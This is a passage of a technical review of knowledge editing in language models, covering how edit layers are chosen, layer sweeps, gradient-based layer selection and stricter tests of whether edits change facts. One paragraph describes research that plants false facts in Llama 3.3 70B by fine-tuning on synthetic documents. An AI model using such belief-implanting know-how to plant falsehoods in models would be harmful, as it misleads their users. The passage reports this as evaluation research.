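| Cheng and colleagues (2025) | ROME, LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 | 5 | Tracing, though the setting matches GPT-J's | Reported, but not applied to the choice |
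| Cheng and colleagues (2025) | MEMIT, LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 | 3–8 | Described as an extension of ROME; matches GPT-J's setting | Reported, but not applied to the choice |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Nine methods, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | EasyEdit's defaults | Taken from EasyEdit | Not cited |
| Jeong and colleagues (2026) | ROME, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | Taken from EasyEdit | Not cited |
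| Jeong and colleagues (2026) | AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 4–8 | Taken from EasyEdit | Not cited |
| Jeong and colleagues (2026) | KLOD, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 22 and 6 | Taken from an earlier fine-tuning method | Not cited |

None of the four later papers uses the 2023 result to choose a layer.

### Was it reasonable to carry on?

There is a good case for keeping the same layers. The edits scored well regardless of why the layer was chosen, and ROME and MEMIT already used an early-to-middle layer for every fact, as Hase and colleagues later advised. A developer who accepted the 2023 result could have kept the same layers in GPT-J and changed only the explanation for them.

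Shared settings also make comparisons easier. If every new method used different layers, readers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the update or the location. This matters most for papers that evaluate existing methods, such as those by Cheng et al., Liu et al. and Suresh et al. If Cheng et al. had moved ROME to a new layer, they would not have been testing the standard version.

This defence has limits. The 2023 tests covered GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and a layer that works well there may not be a good default in LLaMA3 or Qwen2.5. Comparing methods at a common layer is also fair only if that layer suits each method about equally well. That is doubtful for fine-tuning, since Meng and colleagues picked quite different layers for fine-tuning than for ROME in their 2022 searches.

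A less favourable reading is that the negative result changed little because the code, the benchmarks and the standard account of locate-then-edit were already in place. Some would call this a sunk-cost error, but it is one only if a clearly better option was available and researchers passed it over because of the work they had already done. Continued use alone does not show this, since reusing a library that works saves future effort.

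The table fits this reading, since whether researchers cited the result had no visible effect on the layers they chose. But the table would look the same if they had copied the default layers to keep their experiments comparable, or had tested the defaults privately and found them good enough. The layer settings are weak evidence for choosing between these explanations.

The descriptions of tracing are harder to defend than the choice of layer. Good scores and comparable settings are reasons to run ROME at layer 5, but not to write that tracing finds the layer where a particular fact is stored or where an edit will work best. One still can't infer a motive from these descriptions, because authors often take a paper's background section from earlier papers.

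The most useful evidence for separating these readings would be layer sweeps of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit in LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. If the default layers were close to the best ones, keeping them would have done little harm. If other layers were much better, the case for inertia would be stronger, particularly for papers that introduce new methods, where researchers are free to choose their own settings. Such sweeps are practical at the scale of the 2023 study, where one took about eight hours.

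The history of EasyEdit's configuration files could show whether their layer numbers came from traces, sweeps or older models. How researchers choose layers for a new model that has no ready-made file could also help explain why they otherwise copy the defaults. If they usually test several layers, they probably copy defaults to keep results comparable, but if they reuse numbers from a model with a different depth, habit is the more likely explanation.

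A full citation audit could measure the influence of Hase and colleagues' result by recording why later papers cite it and whether those papers choose different layers from papers that don't. Finding out why researchers kept the older account would require asking them.

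## Choosing the edit layer by how well edits work there

A developer who reuses a default layer is relying on a test that someone else ran, often on another model. If the layer predicts edit success and a fact's trace doesn't, as the 2023 result suggests, the developer can instead try edits at every layer of the new model and keep the layer where they work best. The developer doesn't need to know where the model stores facts to run this layer sweep, and will learn little about storage from the results.

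### Early sweeps and their cost

Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, cited Hase and colleagues' finding as their reason for choosing the layer by experiment. Soon after Meta released Llama-3, they made 1,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B with both ROME and MEMIT. They ranked the layers by the ROME paper's combined score.

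Layer 1 performed best (this is the second layer, since numbering starts from zero). Edits there always worked on the edited prompt and 98% of the time on rewordings, with a neighborhood score of about 86%. Layer 1 was also the best in Llama-2-7B, for which earlier researchers had recommended layer 5. The paper lists exactly the same scores for batches of 1,024 edits, so one of its tables is probably mislabelled.

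Yoon and colleagues then used layer 1 for batches of up to 4,096 edits without repeating the sweep. Large batches did the most damage to neighbouring facts, so another layer might have been better for those batches.

In a later study, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo compared diffusion models with autoregressive ones. They moved a window of four adjacent layers through each model and made 500 MEMIT edits at each position. Judged by success on the edited prompts and on rewordings, the best windows were layers 1–4 in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and 7–10 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Many researchers reuse the default layers for these two models. EasyEdit's setting for AlphaEdit, layers 4–8 in both, only partly overlaps with either window.

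Both sweeps suggest that the shared defaults are not the best layers. They may still work nearly as well, because Park and Jo found that edits succeeded across a broad range of layers.

Testing 1,000 facts at each of 32 layers takes 32,000 edits per method. At the two seconds per edit that Meng and colleagues reported for ROME, that is about 18 hours, and larger models take longer. ROME and MEMIT also need separate key statistics for every layer. Testing only 100 facts at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers would take under three hours, and a developer has to do this only once per model. Finding the best layer separately for every fact would multiply the time for each edit by the number of layers.

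### Golden layers

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured how much an editor would gain from knowing the best layer for each fact. They call a layer golden if editing every fact in a test set at that one layer works about as well overall as editing each fact at its own best layer.

The researchers used R-ROME to edit each fact at each layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, on five datasets. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average. Their main measure was rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

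On most datasets, editing the same layer for every fact worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each one. In GPT-2 XL, this single "golden layer" scored 0.9993 on zsRE and 0.987 on CounterFact, while the best layer for each fact scored 1.000 on both. On every dataset except WikiBio, the golden layer scored at least 0.94 in all three models, so choosing the best layer for each fact could have added at most 0.06.

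WikiBio is harder because its edits insert long statements into biographies. The table gives rewrite accuracy on WikiBio, including at the layers that Datta and colleagues selected with tracing and with their own gradient score.

| Model | Best layer for each fact | Golden layer | Gradient score | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.748 | 0.689 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.956 | 0.882 |
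| Gemma3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.812 | 0.682 |

In Gemma3-12B, moving from the layer causal tracing picks to the golden layer gains 0.17, and choosing a layer for each fact gains another 0.08. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a better fixed layer. The additional 0.08 is still worth having, but it is an upper limit because Datta and colleagues picked each fact's best layer after seeing the results.

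They also tested whether the golden layer and the best layer for each fact differed significantly. They report no significant difference in five of 15 cases, but their table shows six. The text omits CounterFact in LLaMA2-7B, where the scores were 0.9995 and 1.0000. The golden layer was therefore significantly worse in the other nine cases.

The best layer for each fact can't score lower than a fixed layer, so the size of the gap between them matters much more than either count. A non-significant result doesn't show that the gap is zero, and a significant gap can be too small to matter. The evidence for golden layers is that the gaps outside WikiBio are small.

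In practice a developer has to choose the layer before seeing the test facts, so Datta and colleagues also chose layers using about 10% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The chosen layer often differed from the best one on the test facts, but usually did nearly as well. On CounterFact in Gemma3-12B, for example, the chosen layer was 8, which scored 0.994 on the test facts, while the best layer, 35, scored 1.000.

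Datta and colleagues conclude that golden layers depend on the model but are largely independent of the data. When they chose a layer on one dataset and used it on another, rewrite accuracy fell by only 0.018 on average. But it fell much more in some cases. On WikiBio in Gemma3-12B, the layer chosen on CounterFact scored 0.681, compared with 0.852 for the layer chosen on WikiBio.

The best layer also depends on the measure. The next table gives the best fixed layer on zsRE for each one. Portability measures whether the model can use the new fact in a further step of reasoning, and the overall score is the average of the other four measures after rescaling.

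| Model | Rewrite | Rewording | Unrelated facts | Portability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19 | 17 | 47 | 29 | 16 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 10 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 18 | 40 | 11 | 22 | 19 |

In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits preserve unrelated facts best at layer 47, the last layer, because edits there have almost no effect on the answer. Choosing a layer by side effects alone would therefore select one where editing fails.

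Some newer methods choose a layer for each fact anyway. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) describes an editor that selects the layer whose MLP neurons respond most strongly to the fact's prompt, measured by the length of their activation vector, and edits that layer and its two neighbours. A strong response does not necessarily mean that the layer stores the fact, since some layers may have larger activations for all text. Showing that the selection helps would require comparing it with the best fixed layer.

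### Layer Gradient Analysis

Datta and colleagues also propose a way to find a good fixed layer without making any edits. Their method, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), chooses the layer

$$G^* = \arg\max_L \sum_i g_{i,L}^T\, g'_{i,L}, \qquad g_{i,L} = \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i), \quad g'_{i,L} = \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K'_i)$$

$Q_i$ is the prompt for fact $i$ in a small sample, $K_i$ is the model's current answer, and $K'_i$ is the new answer. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives the text a high probability, and $\theta_L$ are the MLP weights in layer $L$. The gradient $g_{i,L}$ measures how the loss on the current answer changes with each of these weights, and $g'_{i,L}$ does the same for the new answer.

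LGA computes the product $g_{i,L}^T g'_{i,L}$ by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The product is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. LGA adds the products over all the facts in the sample, excludes layers with outlying scores, and picks the remaining layer with the highest total.

Datta and colleagues argue that a large gradient for the old answer marks a layer where the model can unlearn it, and that a large gradient for the new answer marks one where the model can learn it. They also offer a derivation for a single fact. To first order, the smallest weight change that lowers the loss on the new answer by $\delta$ has size $\delta/\|g'_L\|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score $\phi_L = g_L^T g'_L$ is at most $\|g_L\|\,\|g'_L\|$. If $G$ is the largest value of $\|g_L\|$ at any layer, it follows that

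$$\|\Delta\theta_L\| = \frac{\delta}{\|g'_L\|} \le \frac{\delta\,G}{\phi_L}$$

A higher score therefore guarantees a smaller upper bound on the size of the change, and Datta and colleagues expect smaller changes to do less damage to other knowledge.

The bound is correct, but it doesn't explain why the old answer should matter. Suppose layer A has $g = (3,0)$ and $g' = (2,2)$, while layer B has $g = (0,1)$ and $g' = (0,5)$. Their scores are 6 and 5, so LGA chooses A. But with $\delta = 1$, A needs a change of size 0.35, while B needs only 0.20. If the aim were small changes, the size of the new answer's gradient would be a better guide than the score.

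Datta and colleagues tried that simpler rule on WikiBio. It did exactly as well as LGA in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, but much worse in GPT-2 XL, where its rewrite accuracy was 0.41 compared with LGA's 0.75. So the old answer's gradient helped in one of the three models, and the derivation doesn't explain why.

The unlearning argument also has a problem. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the new answer changes the loss on the old answer by about $-\eta\,g_L^T g'_L$. When the score is positive, teaching the model "Paris" by gradient descent at that layer would also make "Seattle" more likely. LGA may instead pick layers that influence many plausible answers to the prompt, which could make them good places to edit for a reason other than unlearning.

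LGA does only slightly better than causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, its overall score was 1.94% higher on average across three editing methods and four datasets. It did better in every combination except EMMET on WikiBio. On a fifth dataset, WikiRecent, tracing scored 0.746 in LLaMA2-7B and LGA scored 0.745. LGA's gains in rewrite accuracy were sometimes larger, such as on WikiBio in Gemma3-12B.

The difference in speed is larger. LGA ran roughly 30 to 60 times as fast as a full sweep in GPT-2 XL, while tracing sometimes took as long as the sweep.

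The small gap between LGA and tracing doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because tracing here selects one layer for a whole dataset, not a separate layer for each fact.

### The retest in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo found rank correlations between tracing effects and edit success of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, but these don't measure the relationship across individual facts either. Each data point is a window of four adjacent layers, with its average tracing effect and its edit success rate. The traces and the edits also used different sets of facts.

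A high correlation across layers is also fairly easy to get. Neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, so both curves change gradually. If both are high in the early layers and low in the late ones, their rankings will mostly agree. LLaDA's 0.98 is therefore compatible with a near-zero correlation across facts, like the one Hase and colleagues found. Dream's 0.33 is a different kind of negative result, because even its average traces were a poor guide to where edits work.

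Edits can also succeed in a model with weak traces. Park and Jo compared facts to which LLaDA and LLaMA-3 gave similar probabilities, and found that LLaDA's peak tracing effect was only 18–57% as large as LLaMA-3's. MEMIT edits on CounterFact still succeeded 91% of the time in LLaDA, compared with 99% in LLaMA-3.

In one model, average traces also pointed to the wrong token. Tracing effects in DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters, peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token. The test used only 100 facts, and traces did peak at the last subject token in the other five models added for comparison. The result is still useful evidence because Hase and colleagues compared only layers.

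Finally, edits can fail in a well-chosen layer for reasons other than location. In LLaDA, success fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers, while in LLaMA-3 it fell only from 98% to 89%. Diffusion models fill in a long answer gradually, but the search for the new value had used only inputs with the whole answer masked. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the search, LLaDA's success on four-token answers rose to 73% at the same layers. A sweep with the original method could have made those layers look much worse than they were, so a sweep shows how well a layer works with a particular editing method.

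### Fine-tuning editors with tested layers

Fine-tuning can change any part of the network, which leaves many more places to test. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier fine-tuning editors performed poorly in part because they reused locations from locate-then-edit methods. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 zsRE facts at each of 160 locations, five in each of its 32 layers: the whole layer, all of its attention weights, all of its MLP weights, and each of two MLP matrices on its own. They ran similar searches in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

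Edits at nearly every location succeeded almost perfectly on the edited prompts. Success on rewordings of those prompts varied more. It was highest in early layers, around 3–8, with a smaller peak around layers 20–25. Edits in later layers best preserved general abilities, such as arithmetic and translation. The best location therefore depends on how much one values success on rewordings relative to preserving general abilities.

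Yang and colleagues prioritized general abilities because developers can improve performance on rewordings by adding training examples. They chose the MLP down-projection matrix at layer 22 in LLaMA3-8B and layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B, and all of layer 23 in Mistral-7B. Jeong and colleagues later adopted the same layers in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for KLOD.

After 3,000 edits, the resulting method, LocFT-BF, succeeded on about 99% or more of the edited prompts for all three models and all three main datasets. Its success rate averaged 33.7 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

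The choice of layer probably explains little of that lead. Earlier editing methods trained the model on each fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues made repeated passes through the whole set of facts. With the layers unchanged, this raised one older fine-tuning method's success on 1,000 zsRE edits in LLaMA3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. Edits succeed at almost every layer, so the choice of layer matters more for side effects than for success.

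The search also didn't account for damage to unrelated facts. Jeong and colleagues measured this on CounterFact after 3,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. LocFT-BF preserved only 1.9% of the model's earlier predictions on unrelated prompts, while KLOD preserved 44.8% with edits to the same matrix in layer 22. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough and penalises changes to other predictions. A good layer therefore doesn't prevent damage if the training objective allows it. KLOD did less well than LocFT-BF on rewordings, at 47.4% compared with 55.8%.

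Testing every location in Qwen2.5-72B was impractical, so Yang and colleagues tried using either the same layer number as in the 7-billion-parameter model or the same relative depth. Matching relative depth turns layer 6 of 28 into layer 19 of 80. Both shortcuts gave success rates of at least 98.6% in every model up to 72 billion parameters. They are therefore usable, but the high success rates are weak evidence that they found the best layers, because nearly any layer gave similar success in the smaller models.

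### Tracing as a rough guide

Some evidence suggests that using average traces to choose a layer is better than choosing one at random. Datta and colleagues used R-ROME on zsRE to compare tracing with the average result from three randomly chosen layers. The table gives the overall scores.

| Model | Random layers | Tracing | LGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
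| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Layers chosen by tracing beat random layers in all three models. They achieved more than three quarters of LGA's improvement over random layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, and 58% in Gemma3-12B. But the test was small, with only three random layers and one dataset, and the results varied by measure. In Gemma3-12B, the random layers did better on rewordings (0.77 against 0.70), while the layers chosen by tracing did much better at preserving unrelated facts.

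*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares choosing layers by tracing with simply editing the last three layers of Gemma3, for edits that involve images as well as text. Layers chosen by tracing did better on four of five measures. Three of those gains were under half a point, and the fourth, on a second test of generality, was 4.1 points. Choosing layers separately for each input, with a faster method than tracing, added another 1.2 points on that test but lowered the ordinary generality and locality scores.

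Random layers and the last three layers are weak baselines, since Hase and colleagues had already advised editing in early-to-middle layers. Neither comparison includes a fixed early-to-middle layer chosen without tracing. If such a layer worked as well as one chosen from average traces, the traces would add nothing for a developer who already knew that advice.

Tracing makes more sense for an unfamiliar model, where the rule may not apply. Park and Jo used it to check whether diffusion models process facts in the same region as ordinary models, then chose the edit layers by testing edits. Friedman and Song (2026) did something similar with Gemma-2-2B in *Circuit-Diff*. They edited layers 3–10, where blocking the MLP outputs reduced the tracing effect much more than blocking attention did. They also tested eight candidate bands of layers on 1,000 CounterFact facts.

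This is a reasonable use of tracing, because tracing has to identify only a broad band of layers, a token and a type of component. Benz and colleagues likewise conclude from their reworded prompts that tracing may be unsuitable for picking a single layer. But a developer who only wants successful edits would usually do better to run a small sweep, or to use LGA to shortlist a few layers and test edits there.

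## Whether high edit scores show that a fact has changed

The main defence of locate-then-edit methods is that they work, whatever tracing shows. So far, "work" has mostly meant that the new answer becomes more probable when the model completes the edited prompt or a close rewording. An edit can pass that test without changing the fact more widely. For example, an edit might only make the model likely to produce "English" after the name Danielle Darrieux. The model would then complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" just as well as if the edit had replaced French with English wherever the model uses the fact.

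### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues designed two tests to tell these cases apart. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine locate-then-edit methods, making 2,000 edits on each of four datasets in batches of 100. One test adds "not" to the prompt. After the Darrieux edit, the model should no longer complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". In the other test, the model judges whether the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false.

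They also made edits from negated statements ("is not English") and then tested the plain prompt. The table lists MEMIT's results in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns give the percentage of prompts on which the model gave exactly the new answer, and the last gives the percentage of statements it judged true.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | Negated prompt | Plain prompt after negated edit | Judged true |
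|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |

The other eight methods had similar results on negated CounterFact prompts, with the edited models giving the new answer 67–77% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT scored 93.4% on plain CounterFact prompts and 72.2% on negated ones, but the model judged only 37.3% of the new statements true.

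The negation result is not very surprising, because these methods edit at the last token of the subject. In the Darrieux prompt, "not" comes after the name, and attention can't pass information back to earlier tokens, so the edited layer receives the same input at the name with or without "not". Any difference has to arise at later tokens, and the search for the new value never penalises "English" after "is not". The same reasoning applies to the negated edits, where the search raises the probability of "English" after "is not" and the resulting vector also raises it after "is".

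Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets, but their own figures don't support this. On negated Wiki-Counterfact prompts, the edited models gave the new answer only 4–8% of the time in Llama and 2–15% in Qwen. (The paper's text describes these rates as usually higher than on the other datasets, which is the reverse of what its tables show.)

The low rates don't prove that the edited models handled the negation correctly, either. By the usual measure, the new answer was still more probable than the old one on 76–81% of the negated Wiki-Counterfact prompts in Llama. The models may have continued with a word that was neither answer.

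The true-or-false results are more damaging, because making the word "English" more likely doesn't help a model answer "True". They also vary a lot, with AlphaEdit reaching 76.5% on CounterFact in Llama and 31.2% in Qwen. In five of the 72 combinations of method, dataset and model, the true-or-false score was higher than the edit score, although in four of those the edit score was below 40%.

The scoring probably lowers the true-or-false figures somewhat. Liu and colleagues dropped statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, but apparently kept those that went from true to false. They also don't report how often an unedited model accepts its own correct answers under the same "strict fact-checker" prompt.

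### How unedited models handle "not"

The negation test also lacks a baseline. Without knowing how often unedited models repeat their own answers after "not", we can't separate the effect of editing from a weakness the models already had.

Models often repeat their answer when a question is negated. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models plain and negated versions of the same questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its original answer in 71% of the cases it had first answered correctly. The rate was 57% on one benchmark of simple facts and 87% on another. Newer commercial models did better, but GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

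MEMIT scores 69.4% on negated CounterFact prompts and 98.2% on plain ones, so its ratio is also about 71%. The close match is partly luck, since the model versions, prompts and facts differ. But edited facts may well do no worse under negation than facts the model learned in training.

Edits may even be at a disadvantage when judged by how often the model repeats an answer. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Edits often push the new answer's probability close to 1, so we would expect the model to repeat it often even if the edit had changed the fact completely.

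*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to look for the cause outside the edited layers. Six open-weight models chose between two answers to prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". They preferred the right answer on 92–97% of plain prompts but only 45–58% of negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. But adding the negation moved the preference in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. The models do process "not", but attention in the later layers then promotes words associated with the plain version. Disabling that attention raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. MEMIT does not change these later layers.

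A fair test would match each edited fact with an unedited fact that the model is equally confident about, then negate both. Until someone runs that test, the negation results are good evidence that edit scores measure something narrow, but weak evidence that editing handles negation worse than ordinary learning does.

### Old answers that return and other facts that change

The old answer may also remain easy to elicit after an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but goes back to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. They tried three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

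In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with CounterFact prompts and the Wikipedia prefix, the old answer returned in 53% of cases after MEMIT edits, 55% after ROME, 70% after PMET and 73% after AlphaEdit. With the question prefix, the rates were 35–39%. Xie and colleagues built the test set by keeping only cases that already met their definition of superficial editing, so these rates don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

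At the subject's last token, the prefix weakened the new answer, but the old answer still ranked below it throughout the early layers. Particular attention heads in later layers then introduced the old answer at the last token of the prompt. If those heads retrieve the original fact from weights that the edit never touched, this is some of the most direct evidence that edits override old facts without removing them. But the prefixes name or describe the old answer, so heads that copy words from earlier in the prompt could produce much the same pattern.

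Edits can also spread too far. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, found that when ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model's answers about his wife and other relationships also shift towards Britain. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts miss this because they test only the same relation for other subjects.

The choice of token is again the likely cause. At the end of "Marco Reus", the model hasn't yet processed "is a citizen of", so an edit there can't depend on which relation follows. The researchers ran causal tracing with noise on the relation's words and found the strongest average effects at the last relation token. Their method, RETS, edits a middle-to-late MLP layer at that token. On a new test of unrelated facts about the edited subject, it beat earlier locate-then-edit methods by more than 30%.

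In this case, average traces led to an edit with different side effects. But moving the edit to the relation token was not enough, because a plain edit there changed the same relation for other subjects. RETS needs an extra constraint to limit the edit to Marco Reus.

### Realistic questions

The usual scores also depend on how the experimenter gets the answer from the model. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token after being given the correct tokens before it. Suppose the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would have begun with "Illinois". It gets the first word wrong, but given "Massachusetts", it can easily predict the other three words and score 75%.

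Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They used edits to correct a model's wrong answers to these questions. In Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods scored an average of 38.5% when the model had to answer like any other question-answering system, compared with about 96% under the usual tests of model editing.

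That average understates how well locate-then-edit methods did, because it includes GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added modules and scored only 1% and 22%. The locate-then-edit methods R-ROME and MEMIT scored 58.5% and 55.2%. Both still succeeded on about 88% of CounterFact facts in Llama-3-8B under the realistic test.

The team then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8B. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

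| Test | R-ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Scores drop most when the model's answer is allowed to run until the model ends it. The published abstract calls teacher forcing the most severe problem, which fits these figures only if teacher forcing is taken to include the limit it puts on answer length. Some of the failed answers start correctly. One edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, and another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Such answers are useless in practice, but they suggest damage to how the model finishes a sentence more than a failure to insert the fact.

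Results were much worse after 1,000 edits made one after another. With either R-ROME or MEMIT, each of three models answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly. The editing procedure explains part of the drop, since MEMIT did far better when Liu and colleagues edited in batches and protected the earlier edits.

### What neighborhood scores miss

The case that editing works also rests on high neighborhood scores. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu et al.) argues that these scores barely detect side effects. On CounterFact, the true answer only has to remain more probable than the edit's new answer, so the model can change its response completely and still pass. On zsRE, the problem is the reference answers. Only about a third of those sampled matched what Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered before any edit.

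Their alternative compares the model with itself. It takes the $k$ most probable next tokens before and after editing and measures the share that appear in both lists:

$$\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

Here $q$ is a prompt that the edit should not affect, and $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the weights before and after. With $k=1$, the score is the percentage of prompts whose top token stayed the same.

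To compare the measures, they varied the multiplier in MEMIT that protects old associations. Reducing it by a factor of 10,000 lowered the neighborhood score only from 89.7% to 87.1%, but the share of unchanged top tokens fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. The next table compares methods in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch.

| Method | Edit success | Neighborhood | Same top token |
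|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 |

MEMIT's edits did almost no harm by the neighborhood score, yet they changed the top token on nearly a quarter of the neighboring prompts. AlphaEdit, which uses a projection meant to protect old knowledge, changed it on slightly more. WISE changed it on very few, but it also inserted few of the facts.

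The new measure probably overstates the damage to facts. If a model switches from "Ankara" to "the" as its next word and then names Ankara, its answer is the same even though the top token has changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single token doesn't capture everything a model would write.

### Replies and repairs

One reply to all these tests is that nobody has settled what an edit should change. If Marco Reus were British, some other facts about him might reasonably change too. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* describes editing as belief revision, a problem philosophers have worked on for decades without solving, and calls the field's conceptual foundations shaky. This reply works for some side effects, but not for a model that completes a prompt with "English" and then judges the same statement false.

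Adding the missing cases to the edits has helped little so far. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), inserting 1,000 negated facts with AlphaEdit made models slightly better at recognising hallucinations in negated text, but worse on some of the ordinary text.

Training on many documents is more promising. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether the model used them in related tasks and kept to them when challenged. For example, they taught it that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Fine-tuning often succeeded when it used 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, but not for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained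 on a false law of gravity used it in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit. Slocum and colleagues wanted to insert detailed stories, so they had to break each one into single-sentence edits, and AlphaEdit doesn't train on thousands of documents. Still, the method that did best on these stricter tests doesn't involve locating where a fact is stored.

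Some newer editing papers use harder tests. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) adds prompts that cast doubt on the new answer, and *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) checks for responses that state the new fact and then retract it. Others still use the old scores. *BetaEdit* (2026), for example, reports efficacy, generalisation and specificity for up to 10,000 edits on CounterFact and zsRE.

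### Whether tracing might predict a stricter kind of success

The 2023 test has the same limitation as the methods it examined. Hase and colleagues measured success by probabilities on the edited prompt, rewordings of it, and prompts about similar subjects. Their neighborhood score compares the model before and after the edit, but only on the new answer's probability. They didn't test negated prompts, true-or-false questions, or prompts that bring back the old answer. They therefore showed only that tracing doesn't predict how well an edit makes the model produce a given word.

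Tracing might predict which edits last under a stricter test, even though it doesn't predict which ones succeed at first. Suppose a fact's trace is strong at layer 6 and weak at layer 15. An edit at either layer may make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". But the edit at layer 6 might disrupt more of what produced "Seattle", making that answer less likely to return under the stricter test.

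None of the studies discussed here has checked whether causal tracing predicts which edits change a fact. A first test would need no new editing method. Researchers could trace the facts that Liu and colleagues edited and see whether those with stronger traces at the edited layers do better on true-or-false questions. Scores on these questions ranged from 27% to 77% on CounterFact, so they also avoid the ceiling that weakened the main 2023 regression. A fuller test would edit each fact at several layers, as the 2023 study did, and record whether the old answer returns.

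Negated prompts probably won't help much, because the edited layer receives the same input at the subject whichever layer it is, and unedited models also fail on these prompts. The return of old answers is a better candidate. But if Xie and colleagues are right that old answers come back through later attention heads, traces of those heads may predict their return better than the MLP traces that Hase and colleagues used.

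## Whether localization helps to remove knowledge

An edit can succeed by outweighing the old fact, so an editor doesn't have to know where the model stores it. Removal seems different, because weights that still hold someone's memorised phone number are a risk even after the model stops giving it. Hase and colleagues found that tracing scores didn't help with erasing facts, but they didn't check whether the answers could come back. Unlearning researchers do check this, and they often share the assumption that one should find the knowledge before changing the weights.

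### How localized unlearning works

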